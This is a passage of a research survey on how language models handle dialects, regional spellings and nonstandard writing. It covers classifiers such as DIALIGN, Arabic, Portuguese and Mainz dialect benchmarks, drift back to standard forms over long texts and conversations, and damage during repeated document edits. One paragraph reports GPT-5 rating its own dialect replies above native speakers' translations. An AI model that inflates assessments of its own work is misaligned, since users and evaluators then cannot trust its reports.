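Oh and colleagues argue that a model should avoid much of its reader's grammar. They asked native speakers how common each grammatical feature of their dialect is and whether a model should use it in its own replies. The speakers rejected up to 90% of the features for models, depending on the dialect. Every speaker rated "like" as a common filler (as in "I am, like, really tired") and said a model should not use it.

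The researchers then showed other native speakers of six dialects two versions of the same assistant reply. One used grammar that people use in the dialect, and the other used only the grammar that the annotators had approved for models. The speakers preferred the version limited to approved grammar in about 81% of pairs and the other version in 4%. The preference for approved grammar was strongest for Irish English, at 99%, and weakest for Indian English, at 53%. Speakers complained about "youse", the filler "like" and missing articles. Both versions had regional spelling and vocabulary, so the result doesn't show that speakers want replies in American English.

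This objection applies only when the assistant speaks for itself. If the Nairobi writer asks the model to change the date in the invitation, leaving out the article is the writer's choice, because the writer will send the text under their own name. A model that adds the article after being told not to has failed to follow the instruction, even if using it would be sensible in the model's own replies. The same is true if the writer asks the model to draft a message to a cousin in Kenyan English, because the cousin will read it as the writer's.

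Oh and colleagues also found that models followed rules about spelling and vocabulary well but tended to return to grammar that standard American English accepts, even when the prompt explicitly asked for dialect grammar. The researchers had to apply the grammatical rules one at a time, so a user who wants particular grammar may need to name each feature and check for it. The researchers don't report how often the models failed.

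Some mistakes went in the other direction, with models writing as if any English that isn't American must be British. Models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australian readers, although Australians say "eggplant". They changed "organize" to "organise" in Canadian text and often used British spelling for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

### How DIALIGN classifies a text

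Counting "colour" and "color" is a simple way to check for British English, but many short answers contain no such word. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, developed a method called DIALIGN that also considers grammar and common phrases. It works in five steps:

1. A program divides the text into every possible run of two to five consecutive words. It discards runs that contain names or consist only of very common words like "of the".
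2. It looks up how often each remaining phrase occurs in American and in British books, using Google Books data from 1950 to 2022. It discards phrases missing from either collection.
3. It calculates which way each phrase points, and how strongly:

> evidence = log₂(American frequency ÷ British frequency)

4. It multiplies the size of this evidence by a weight, so that phrases with similar frequencies in both collections count for little:

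> weight = difference between the two frequencies ÷ sum of the two frequencies

The weight is 1.5 times as large if the phrase contains a word from a list of 1,813 matched pairs, such as "color" and "colour".

5. It adds up the evidence for each variety. The American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals, and the program labels the text American if this score is above 50%.

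In this example with invented frequencies, only two phrases from a text remain after filtering. "At the weekend" is eight times as common in British books, so its evidence is −3 and its weight is 7/9, which adds 2.33 to the British total. "The color of" is four times as common in American books, so its evidence is 2 and its weight is 3/5 × 1.5, or 0.9, which adds 1.8 to the American total. The American score is 1.8/4.13, or 44%, so DIALIGN would label the text British despite the American spelling.

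Nayeem and Rafiei checked DIALIGN on 750 American news passages from HuffPost and 750 British ones from the BBC. It was right 93.18% of the time, with a precision of 90.67% and a recall of 96.25%. If precision and recall refer to American English, the variety under study, they also reveal how often it mislabels British writing. A recall of 96.25% means that it recognised about 722 of the 750 American passages. Those 722 were 90.67% of all the passages it labelled American, so it must have used that label about 796 times. The other 74 passages were British, which is about 10% of the British total. By the same reckoning, it labelled about 4% of the American passages British. (If the measures refer to British English, the two error rates are the other way round.)

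Even a model that wrote perfect British English would therefore probably not get an American share of zero.

### Asking for British English

To test the effect of an instruction, Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models 300 encyclopedic questions from Google searches and 300 conversational ones from Reddit. They removed any question containing a word from their list, so that the question could not suggest a spelling. The prompts asked for a 50-word answer in either "English" or "British English (en-GB)" and were otherwise the same.

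The table gives the percentage of answers that DIALIGN labelled American for seven of the models.

| Model | Encyclopedic, "English" | Encyclopedic, "British English" | Conversational, "English" | Conversational, "British English" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 | 40.5 |
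| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 47.3 | 69.0 | 30.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.7 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 |

The instruction reduced the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to encyclopedic questions that DIALIGN labelled American from 75.67% to 42.33%. DIALIGN's errors explain little of the remaining 42.33%. If it mislabels answers as often as it mislabels news, the true shares were about 76% and 38%, so the instruction halved the number of American answers.

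DIALIGN has to label almost every text as American or British, but a 50-word answer about volcanoes may contain nothing that a British editor would change. The label then depends on small differences in how often American and British books use ordinary phrases, so it would be wrong to conclude that Claude disobeyed the instruction in 38% of its answers. Nayeem and Rafiei do not report how often the models wrote "color" after being asked for British English, which would matter to a user who cares about spelling. British writers' answers to the same questions would also help show what score to expect from a model that followed the instruction fully.

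The comparison between models is easier to interpret because all of them answered the same questions. The instruction lowered the American share by at least 24 percentage points for the seven larger models, but by only 3 to 8 points for the three smallest. One of those three, StableLM 2, comes from a British company.

Under the British instruction, longer answers also looked more American, with an average American score of 47% for answers of up to 50 words and 59% for those of 76 to 100 words. This difference may be due to which models wrote the long answers rather than to length itself, because StableLM 2, which hardly responded to the instruction, wrote much longer answers than most of the other models.

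These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The researchers also used only one wording and generated one answer per question. The results show that naming a variety can have a large but incomplete effect, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

### Arabic dialects and the written standard

Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic later, mostly at school. They use the standard for formal writing and the dialect for nearly everything else. The dialects have no official spelling and can differ greatly from one another and from the standard. A chatbot that answers a casual message in Modern Standard Arabic can therefore sound much stiffer than one that writes "center" to a British reader.

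Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries. One task used prompts written in the dialect, and another asked in English for an answer in a named dialect. The researchers scored each answer by multiplying classifiers' estimates of how dialectal it was and how likely it was to come from the right country. An answer with estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.4, or 40%.

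When the request was in English, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for four of the eight dialects. Prompts written in the dialect worked better, but nearly all the scores were below 50%. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because many sentences are normal in several neighbouring countries and a classifier has to divide its estimate among them. But the combined score rose and fell almost exactly with how dialectal the answers were. When the models missed the requested dialect, they usually wrote Modern Standard Arabic.

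The models seemed able to write the dialects to some extent but strongly defaulted to the standard. Egyptian and Syrian raters found the answers from GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ fluent and responsive to the request, but mostly not in the right dialect. Judging by their scores, fluency did not suffer when a model did write dialect. Command R+ scored higher for every dialect and type of text when the prompt included five examples. One of the researchers, chatting with ChatGPT in Egyptian Arabic, needed 14 turns to get it to answer in the same dialect.

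Some newer models do not appear to fall back on the standard language when asked for dialect. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) included a task in which models translated dialogues from Modern Standard Arabic into the dialects of 13 countries. On a scale from 0 (fully standard) to 1 (fully dialectal), native speakers' translations averaged 0.61, GPT-5's 0.61 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.67. Some small models still stayed close to the standard, with Qwen3-8B averaging 0.10 and Hala-9B, a model built for Arabic, averaging 0.06.

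The large models had more trouble choosing the right dialect. In another task, they had to continue a dialogue in a named country's dialect, and a language classifier confirmed that dialect in 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The classifier probably accounts for some of the misses. When the models were asked for Modern Standard Arabic, which they write easily, it confirmed only 72% and 76% of their replies. It also counted a reply in a neighbouring country's dialect as entirely wrong, though a reader from the region might not.

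The results looked much better when Al Kautsar and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate the replies. It gave its own dialect replies an average of 0.96 out of 1. In the translation task, it rated its own output 4.65 out of 5 for using the right regional forms, and the native speakers' translations 4.26. The native speakers may have translated more freely, but they probably knew their own dialects at least as well as GPT-5 did. A model should therefore not be the only judge of its own writing, at least for dialect.

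Training can also change the default. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, Barmandah (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Saudi model on about 5,500 synthetic exchanges in two Saudi dialects. In one version, each request began with a tag naming the dialect. The average probability a classifier assigned to Modern Standard Arabic fell from 32.63% to 6.21%, and the share of answers it labelled Gulf Arabic rose from 48% to 84%. A version trained without the tags did nearly as well, at 9.26% and 81%, so most of the improvement came from the examples rather than the tags.

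The overlap between each answer and the others also rose, from 0.02 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the model had learned some stock phrases along with the dialect. The classifier can't distinguish Saudi dialects from other Gulf Arabic. Native Saudi speakers gave the tagged version about 69 out of 100 for correct dialect, compared with 28 for Llama 3.1 8B. Barmandah released neither the data nor the trained model, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

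### Words a model does not know

Models have seen very little of the dialect of Mainz, in western Germany, and they rarely produce its words correctly. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* tests models on words from a 1966 dictionary, such as "Schimmes" for "hunger". Given the definitions, the best open model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 1.51% of the dialect words right, or about 28 of 1,851, and the average was 0.56%.

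Spelling differences account for some of these failures, because only an exact match counted. They can't explain the results of the reverse task, in which the models had to define a dialect word in standard German. The best model gave an acceptable definition 6.27% of the time. In the same test with English words, most models defined 80% to 92% of them correctly.

The test is biased, since the dialect is losing its distinctive words and some of those in the 1966 dictionary may be unfamiliar even to people in Mainz. It also covers only isolated words and no closed commercial models. Still, the contrast with Arabic matters when writing prompts. Command R+ could understand dialectal Arabic but needed encouragement to write it. Asking more firmly will not make a model produce "Schimmes" if it has never learned the word, but supplying a word list might.

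### Lowercase, missing punctuation and invented spellings

Any capable model can write in all lowercase, since this requires no knowledge of a dialect, and a program can check the output by searching for capitals. Without the instruction, a model will normally capitalise the first word of a sentence, so almost all lowercase sentence openings can be credited to the instruction. This makes the result easier to interpret than that of the British English test, in which DIALIGN labelled a quarter of the default answers British.

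The tester has to define the rule precisely. "No punctuation" might or might not include the apostrophe in "don't", and a user who asks for lowercase might still expect "NASA" in capitals. If the prompt doesn't cover these cases, a capital in the output may result from the ambiguity rather than a failure to follow the instruction.

Compliance can be scored at each place where the instruction applies or for the reply as a whole, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a model is told to write in lowercase, and its reply has a capital in one of the 14 places where capitals would normally stand. It followed the instruction in 93% of the places, but the reply as a whole fails. A poet who wants a lowercase poem would have to correct it by hand, so the whole-reply score is closer to that user's experience. The score by place is better for finding out where the model reverts to standard capitalization,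 for example in names or after a line break. Capitals and punctuation are worth scoring this closely because they were among the things that Gemini 3 Pro most often standardized in Humphries and Leddy's transcription test, even though the prompt told it to retain them.

Invented spellings are harder to score. If the user supplies a list, such as "nite" for "night" and "thru" for "through", a program can check each occurrence. But a model could avoid errors by never using the listed words, so the tester should choose a topic that makes them hard to avoid and report how often they came up.

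Without a list, the model has to work out the writer's habit and extend it. Suppose the Nairobi writer asks for another sentence about the music, in the same style as "It will be so much funnnn." A reply like "The music will be sooo good" would fit, and so would "soooo". Stretching every word would be a caricature, for the same reason that too much Singlish was. A program can compare how often the model and the writer stretch words, but a person has to judge whether the writer might have stretched the words the model chose.

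Deliberate typing errors also raise the question of which errors are believable. A novelist who wants a letter from a hurried character might accept "certianly" or "shpuld" but not "sertunlee", which suggests someone who spells by ear. A test that only counts words missing from a dictionary would treat all three as successes. The tester could ask for a fixed number of typing errors, use a program to count them, sort them by type, and compare the mixture with errors that people really made.

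## Drift back to the standard over long outputs and conversations

A model asked for British spelling may write "colour" in its first paragraph and "color" in its tenth. This could be drift, meaning that the model switches to standard forms more often as the text or conversation gets longer, or it could be an occasional slip that happened to come late.

### Telling drift from a steady slip rate

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of standardizing each nonstandard form, regardless of its position, and a story contains 100 of them. The chance that all 100 survive is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so about 87% of such stories will contain at least one slip, even though the model is as reliable at the end as at the beginning.

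Now suppose the risk rises steadily from 1% for the first form to 3% for the last. This model drifts, but 87% of its stories still contain a slip, because the average risk is the same. Marking whole stories as passes or failures can't distinguish the two models, so a tester has to record where each slip occurs.

To plot drift, the tester groups the forms by position (the first ten, the next ten and so on) and shows the share that the model standardized in each group, across many texts. A flat line means a steady slip rate, and a rising line means drift. Logistic regression tests for the same pattern without grouping the forms:

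> log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × position

Here *p* is the probability that the model standardizes a form, and a positive *b* means this probability rises with position. For a conversation, the tester replaces position with the turn number.

Drift is hard to detect when slips are rare. At a 2% slip rate, ten stories with 100 forms each would produce about 20 slips. A split of 8 in the first halves of the stories and 12 in the second halves would be weak evidence of drift, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about half the time. With a hundred stories and a split of 80 to 120, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The tester should again estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts.

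A model can appear to drift because the later forms are harder to keep, as may happen when a character with a strong dialect enters halfway through a story. The tester can rule this out by placing the same forms early in some versions and late in others.

### Tests within one long output

No published test appears to track dialect or spelling by position within a single long text. Nayeem and Rafiei found that longer answers looked more American under a British instruction, but they compared separate answers, not the beginning and end of the same one.

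In the closest test, Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini strings of unrelated words and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. A program worked out the correct output in advance, so each replacement was a separate trial with a known position. Over 642,430 trials, accuracy fell later in the text and as the number of rules grew. The model could handle about 37 rules at once and still make 95% of the replacements correctly.

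A rule such as "write 'nite' for 'night'" has the same form, so a model given a long list of invented spellings might have similar limits. But GPT-4o mini had no standard spelling to return to in this test. The result is evidence that a model can apply simple rules less reliably as it goes on, which is only one way it might lose a dialect.

Benchmarks with meaningful text show a similar decline, but it is harder to interpret. In LongGenBench, which Kutomanov reviews, a model has to mention particular facts at particular places, such as a birthday in the diary entry for 29 June. Performance dropped noticeably after about 4,000 tokens. Models also left out more of the required parts in longer texts. Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of them when the target was 16,000 tokens and 66% when it was 32,000. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a task with 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet a constraint.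 No model got more than 40 of those 100 right. A test of spelling would again need to count missing passages separately.

### European Portuguese over three turns

The most direct evidence of drift in a language variety comes from conversations. *P3B3*, published in June 2026, measures whether models write European or Brazilian Portuguese. The two varieties differ in vocabulary (a bus is an "autocarro" in Portugal and an "ônibus" in Brazil), forms of address and grammar. Two linguists wrote 74 dialogues on everyday topics, with 203 user messages in total, and avoided wording that would suggest either variety. In one dialogue, a user whose car is being repaired asks about other transport, so the model will probably need a word for "bus".

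The researchers ran the dialogues on 20 models in three settings: asking for Brazilian Portuguese, asking for European Portuguese, and not mentioning a variety. When they asked for a variety, they did so only in the first turn.

They scored the replies with two classifiers and with Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, which rated each reply from 0 (Brazilian) to 10 (European). Two linguists rated 200 replies to check these scores. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.69 between the two linguists. Against the linguists' ratings, kappa was 0.42 and 0.57 for the classifiers and 0.81 for Gemini with the best of five judging prompts. A judge can score above 0.69 if it is compared with the linguists' average, which is less noisy than either one's ratings. The researchers chose the best prompt using the same 200 replies, but this can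 have made little difference because all five reached at least 0.79.

The table gives Gemini's scores for nine of the models, rescaled to run from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European).

| Model | No variety requested | Brazilian requested | European requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.7 | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
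| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 |
| AMALIA-9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |

Asking for European Portuguese raised OLMo-3-7B's score by less than six points, to 23.3, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 99.8. Gemini judged its own replies, but they also scored 98.7 with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and 99.3 with the better classifier. OLMo's low score may be partly due to a weak command of Portuguese, since about 6% of its replies were not mainly in Portuguese.

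A model with a strong default can still respond well to instructions. Sabiá-4, built for Brazilian Portuguese, had the most Brazilian default of the 20 models but still scored 87.2 when asked for European Portuguese. AMALIA-9B, trained for European Portuguese, was the hardest to shift toward Brazilian.

The researchers then compared the first three turns. Most models that complied strongly at first continued to do so, but Llama did not. Those that complied weakly at first tended to move toward Brazilian Portuguese. Linguists who read some of the replies found that weaker models often mixed European vocabulary with Brazilian grammar, so a test that counted only words like "autocarro" would have overestimated their compliance.

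Only 43 of the 74 dialogues have a third turn, so the averages for that turn cover fewer topics. This change in topics probably doesn't explain the drift, because scores stayed level in the other two settings. But in those settings, many models were already close to the Brazilian end of the scale, so their scores could move little further toward it. Three turns are too few to show whether the drift continues or stops.

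Averages like these include both replies that never complied and replies that stopped complying. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) separates the two in a test of coding assistants. The researchers told a model to store all prices as whole numbers of cents, made an unrelated request and then asked for the full program. They counted only trials in which the model obeyed the rule at first.

Keeping only the dialogues whose first reply complied can create a false appearance of drift when compliance is partly random. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of writing European Portuguese in any given reply. If a tester keeps only the dialogues whose first reply was in European Portuguese, compliance will seem to fall from 100% in the first turn to 70% in the second, even though the model hasn't drifted. The tester should use the first turn only to select dialogues and look for a trend in the turns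 after it.

### Personas over a hundred turns

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, studied much longer conversations, but they tested manner rather than dialect. They used system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to tell three models to be either sarcastic or cold. Each model replied to 100 scripted users over 100 turns under each prompt and without either, producing 90,000 replies in all. A language model rated qualities such as rudeness, empathy and resemblance to a human on a seven-point scale.

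For each reply, the researchers calculated how far the persona had moved the model from its own default:

> distance from default = |score with the persona − score without it|

Both scores come from the same turn of the same script. This matters because a user's later messages might make any model more sympathetic, with or without a persona. The distance shrinks only if the two sets of replies become more alike.

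| Model | Sarcastic: distance in early → late turns | Cold: distance in early → late turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

All three models moved toward their defaults under both personas. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost very little.

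Some of this drift may be specific to rudeness, because developers train models to be polite and the sarcastic prompt told them to try to annoy the user. The sarcastic persona faded more than twice as fast in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. Training should not discourage a spelling such as "colour" in the same way. The software also kept only a sliding window of each conversation in the model's context. If the persona prompt ever fell outside that window, the model could no longer have followed it.

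The same measure would work for spelling or dialect. A tester could run a conversation with and without a request for Kenyan English, score both versions at each turn and see whether the gap narrows.

Drift can also lead away from the default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models moved away from their usual assistant persona without being asked to in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing.

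### Giving an instruction once or every turn

Repeating an instruction can prevent much of the loss. *DIAL* (2026) mainly presents a method for steering models through their internal activity, but it also compares that method with ordinary prompts over ten turns. The researchers told a model to express a concept, such as "Shakespeare", and two other models rated how strongly each reply expressed it, from 0 to 2.

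When the instruction appeared only in the first turn, the average rating fell from 1.44 for the first reply to 0.64 for the second and 0.20 for the tenth. Replies with no instruction scored 0.16, so the instruction had almost no effect by the tenth reply. When the researchers restated it in every turn, the tenth reply still scored 1.27.

About two-thirds of the loss came between the first and second replies, which is very sudden for a gradual weakening. The model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request. The same may be true in *P3B3*, where the instruction also came in the first turn. The instruction in a drift test should therefore explicitly cover every reply, so that dropping it is clearly a failure to follow it.

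Other tests also support reminders. In MMMT-IF, another benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, models must follow a growing set of formatting rules over up to 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by 22.3 percentage points on average. A writer who asks for a story one chapter at a time could therefore repeat "use British spelling" with each request. Repeated edits to one document carry a further risk because each edit starts from the previous version.

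Drift may also depend on how precisely an instruction determines the output. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 formatting instructions late in a long coding session. When asked to answer with no preamble, the model wrote replies 13.8 times as long as it did after a filler conversation. The session made no difference when the instruction called for one word or an exact piece of code. A model might likewise follow a list of exact spellings for longer than a request to "keep my voice", although a chapter in dialect gives it hundreds of chances to slip, compared with one in a one-word answer.

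### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift usually settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They compared several open models with GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

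They describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence equation:

> *D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + noise − effect of any reminder

*D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, and *g* is the systematic part of its change. If *g* is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence settles around the value at which *g* is zero. A reminder lowers the divergence further.

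To estimate that value, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

> *D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *D*ₜ

The predicted change is zero when the divergence equals −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a stable level of 20.4. The predicted change is a fall of 2.3 at a divergence of 22 and a rise of 2.0 at 19.

A negative slope is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back, because random numbers also produce one. After a six, the next roll of a die is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher. Plotting the change against the current roll gives a slope of exactly −1, although no roll affects the next. Three of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report are within 0.05 of −1. Their data are consistent with divergence that varies randomly around a constant average. This is still evidence against steady deterioration, but only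 over the eight turns of this task.

The task was also unusual because models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal academic style while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. Reminders lowered the estimated stable level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. In a second test, where models played customers with a fixed goal, reminders reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%.

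Even if drift levels off, the output may by then contain too few nonstandard forms. The ratings in *DIAL* also leveled off, but close to where they would have been with no instruction. Standardization can't increase forever, and would probably stop near the model's default rate. Writers need to know how many nonstandard forms survive at that point, which divergence from GPT-4.1 doesn't measure.

### Why a model might drift

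One proposed explanation is that the instruction loses influence as text accumulates. In a language model, a mechanism called attention weights how much each earlier token affects the next one. These weights add up to 1, so each new token can leave a smaller share for the instruction. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would receive 10% of it in a 500-token context and 1% in a 5,000-token context.

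Real models don't spread attention evenly, so *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) directly measured how a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave small open models two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the models' internal activity at various points in the passage. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, it shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^−α, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves 20% to 28% of the difference.

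When Xiang increased the models' attention to the prompt, the models followed instructions better but also began repeating them in their output. This supports the idea that attention contributes to drift. Li and colleagues (2024) had also attributed drift to weakening attention. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), their study found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

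Length is not always the main cause of drift. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested whether models kept to constraints while developing ideas over several turns. Adherence fell when the conversation put the models under pressure, but the number of tokens did not significantly predict how much it fell.

The model's own output may also cause drift, since each "color" it writes makes a later "center" more likely, but the same effect can help it keep British spelling once it has written "colour". This could explain why models that began with strong European Portuguese in *P3B3* tended to keep it, while weaker ones drifted. Xiang similarly suggests that a trait such as the language of a prompt persists mainly through the text the model has already written.

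Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) measured this influence for spelling in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*. They gave Google's T5 sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, …, and tree" and compared the probabilities of a British and an American spelling in the gap. Directly after a British word, the British spelling had a probability of 61%. With ten neutral words in between, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance. After an American word, the probability of the American spelling fell only from 86% to 83% over the same distance. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, with the British figure falling from 64% to 51%.

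The models spelled less consistently than their training text. In T5's training data, when a word with two spellings appeared after a British spelling in the same text, it was British 73% of the time. Nielsen and colleagues also trained T5 further on text with perfectly consistent spelling, half of it British and half American. After that, the distance between the two words no longer mattered, but T5's rate of British spelling after an earlier British one was still only about 57%. T5 and GPT-2 are far weaker than current models and received no instruction about spelling, so these results show that earlier spellings can influence later ones but don't measure how strong that influence is in current models.

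A model that imitates its own slips can drift even if the instruction keeps its full influence. Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of standardizing each form, and every slip adds one percentage point to the risk for all later forms. By the hundredth form, the average risk will be about 5.4%. In a text with no slips so far, the risk will still be 2%.

A tester could check whether a model drifts because it imitates its own slips or because the instruction loses influence. The tester would stop the model partway through a story, replace several of its nonstandard forms with standard ones, and have it continue from both the altered and unaltered versions. More slips after the altered version would point to imitation. If slips also became more common as the story continued from a version with every nonstandard form intact, the instruction would probably be losing influence, and repeating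 it halfway through should lower the rate again.

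## Changes outside the part the user asked to edit

A writer who asks a model for one small change to a finished story may get it back with other words changed too. More of the story is at risk if the model writes it all out again than if it changes only the relevant words.

### Regeneration and local replacement

Suppose a writer has this invented passage in Scots and wants to rename Rab as Tam:

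> Rab wisnae in. His mither telt me Rab had gane doon tae the watter wi his rod, an Rabbie never cam hame afore dark.

"Rabbie" is a pet form of Rab, so it should become "Tammie". The other 21 words should stay the same, and 12 of them are Scots forms, such as "wisnae" for "wasn't", that a model would normally write differently.

In regeneration, the model writes out the whole passage with the new name, so it has to reproduce all 12 Scots forms and could standardize any of them. The losses add up over repeated edits. If a story has 1,000 such forms and each has a 0.1% chance of changing per edit, the writer will lose about one form in each edit and about ten over ten edits.

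In local replacement, the model writes only a short command, which a program applies to the stored text. The command might replace "Rab wisnae in" with "Tam wisnae in" and leave the rest of the story untouched. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) gives a different reason to prefer local edits: regeneration uses computing time on text the user already has.

The model can still standardize dialect inside a find-and-replace command. If it writes "Tam wasn't in" as the replacement, the writer loses "wisnae", so replacing only the name is safer than replacing the whole sentence. If it searches for "Rab wasn't in" instead of "Rab wisnae in", the program finds no match, and the writer keeps the dialect but doesn't get the new name.

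Failed edits can make a method look better at preservation than it is. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) includes a test on 64 sentence edits from Wikipedia, using a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write find-and-replace commands. The commands took effect in only 7 of the 64 cases (10.9%). The method scored well for preserving the surrounding text mainly because it left most sentences unchanged.

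### Edits that should spread

Local replacement can also change too little. Replacing only the whole word "Rab" with "Tam" leaves "Rabbie" unchanged, while replacing every "Rab" turns "Rabbie" into "Tambie". *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in business documents, where one company may appear as "Microsoft", "MS" and "MSFT". Its method maps which passages depend on one another and gives the model only the passages connected to each edit. Across six models, the average consistency score rose from 57% to 76%.

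Some passages that depend on an edit don't contain the edited words. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) asked models to change facts in artificial research papers, such as reducing the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. A sentence calling the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling" then has to change as well. The best model updated only 70.5% of the sentences that described the old fact indirectly. In the Scots story, a rhyme on Rab's name would also have to change if the name did.

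An assistant with editing tools can still damage text outside the part it was asked to edit. In *WordInferBench*, the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, was asked to change the formatting of one object in a Word file. It could use Python or Word's programming interface, so it didn't need to retype the document. When it had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the file, about 10% of its 280 outputs failed the check for changes elsewhere. Changed text was a common failure across the benchmark, although the tasks involved only formatting. The paper doesn't report how many of the failures involved text or whether any involved spelling.

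### Editing a document and reversing the edit

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage from repeated edits without needing a correct answer for each edit. They gave a model an instruction and then, in a new session, the opposite instruction. For example, the model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

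The test covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes and fiction to computer code and music notation. The researchers collected 310 real documents, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and wrote five to ten reversible edits for each. They ran 19 models through ten pairs of edits per document. To distract the models, they also included files in the prompt that were on related topics but not needed for the edits. The table shows the average share of content that five of the models preserved.

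| Model | After 2 edits (%) | After 10 edits (%) | After 20 edits (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Even the three best models lost an average of 25% of the content by the end. In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60% after 100 edits. The model also did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

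A model could get a perfect score by ignoring both instructions. Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 review 12,409 individual edits. It classified 93.8% of them as attempts at all or part of the instruction. Partial attempts may have raised the scores somewhat, because a simpler edit is easier to reverse.

For every model, at least 80% of the loss came from a few large failures, which were pairs of edits that lowered the score by ten points or more. The tasks partly explain this, because splitting and merging a ledger requires the model to reorganise the whole document, and it can easily lose entries. Renaming a character does not require this, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much of a story a rename would damage.

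### Whether editing tools helped

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running Python programs. After 20 edits, the models scored an average of six points lower than they had without the tools. GPT-5.2's score dropped the least, from 66.1% without tools to 63.4% with them.

This is weak evidence against local replacement because the models often didn't use it. The tools did not include a find-and-replace command, although a model could write one in Python. GPT-4.1 edited only by writing out files, which meant regenerating the text, in 75% of its tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. The researchers also avoided tasks that a short program could complete, and a simple rename is nearly such a task.

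### Whether the damage included spelling or style

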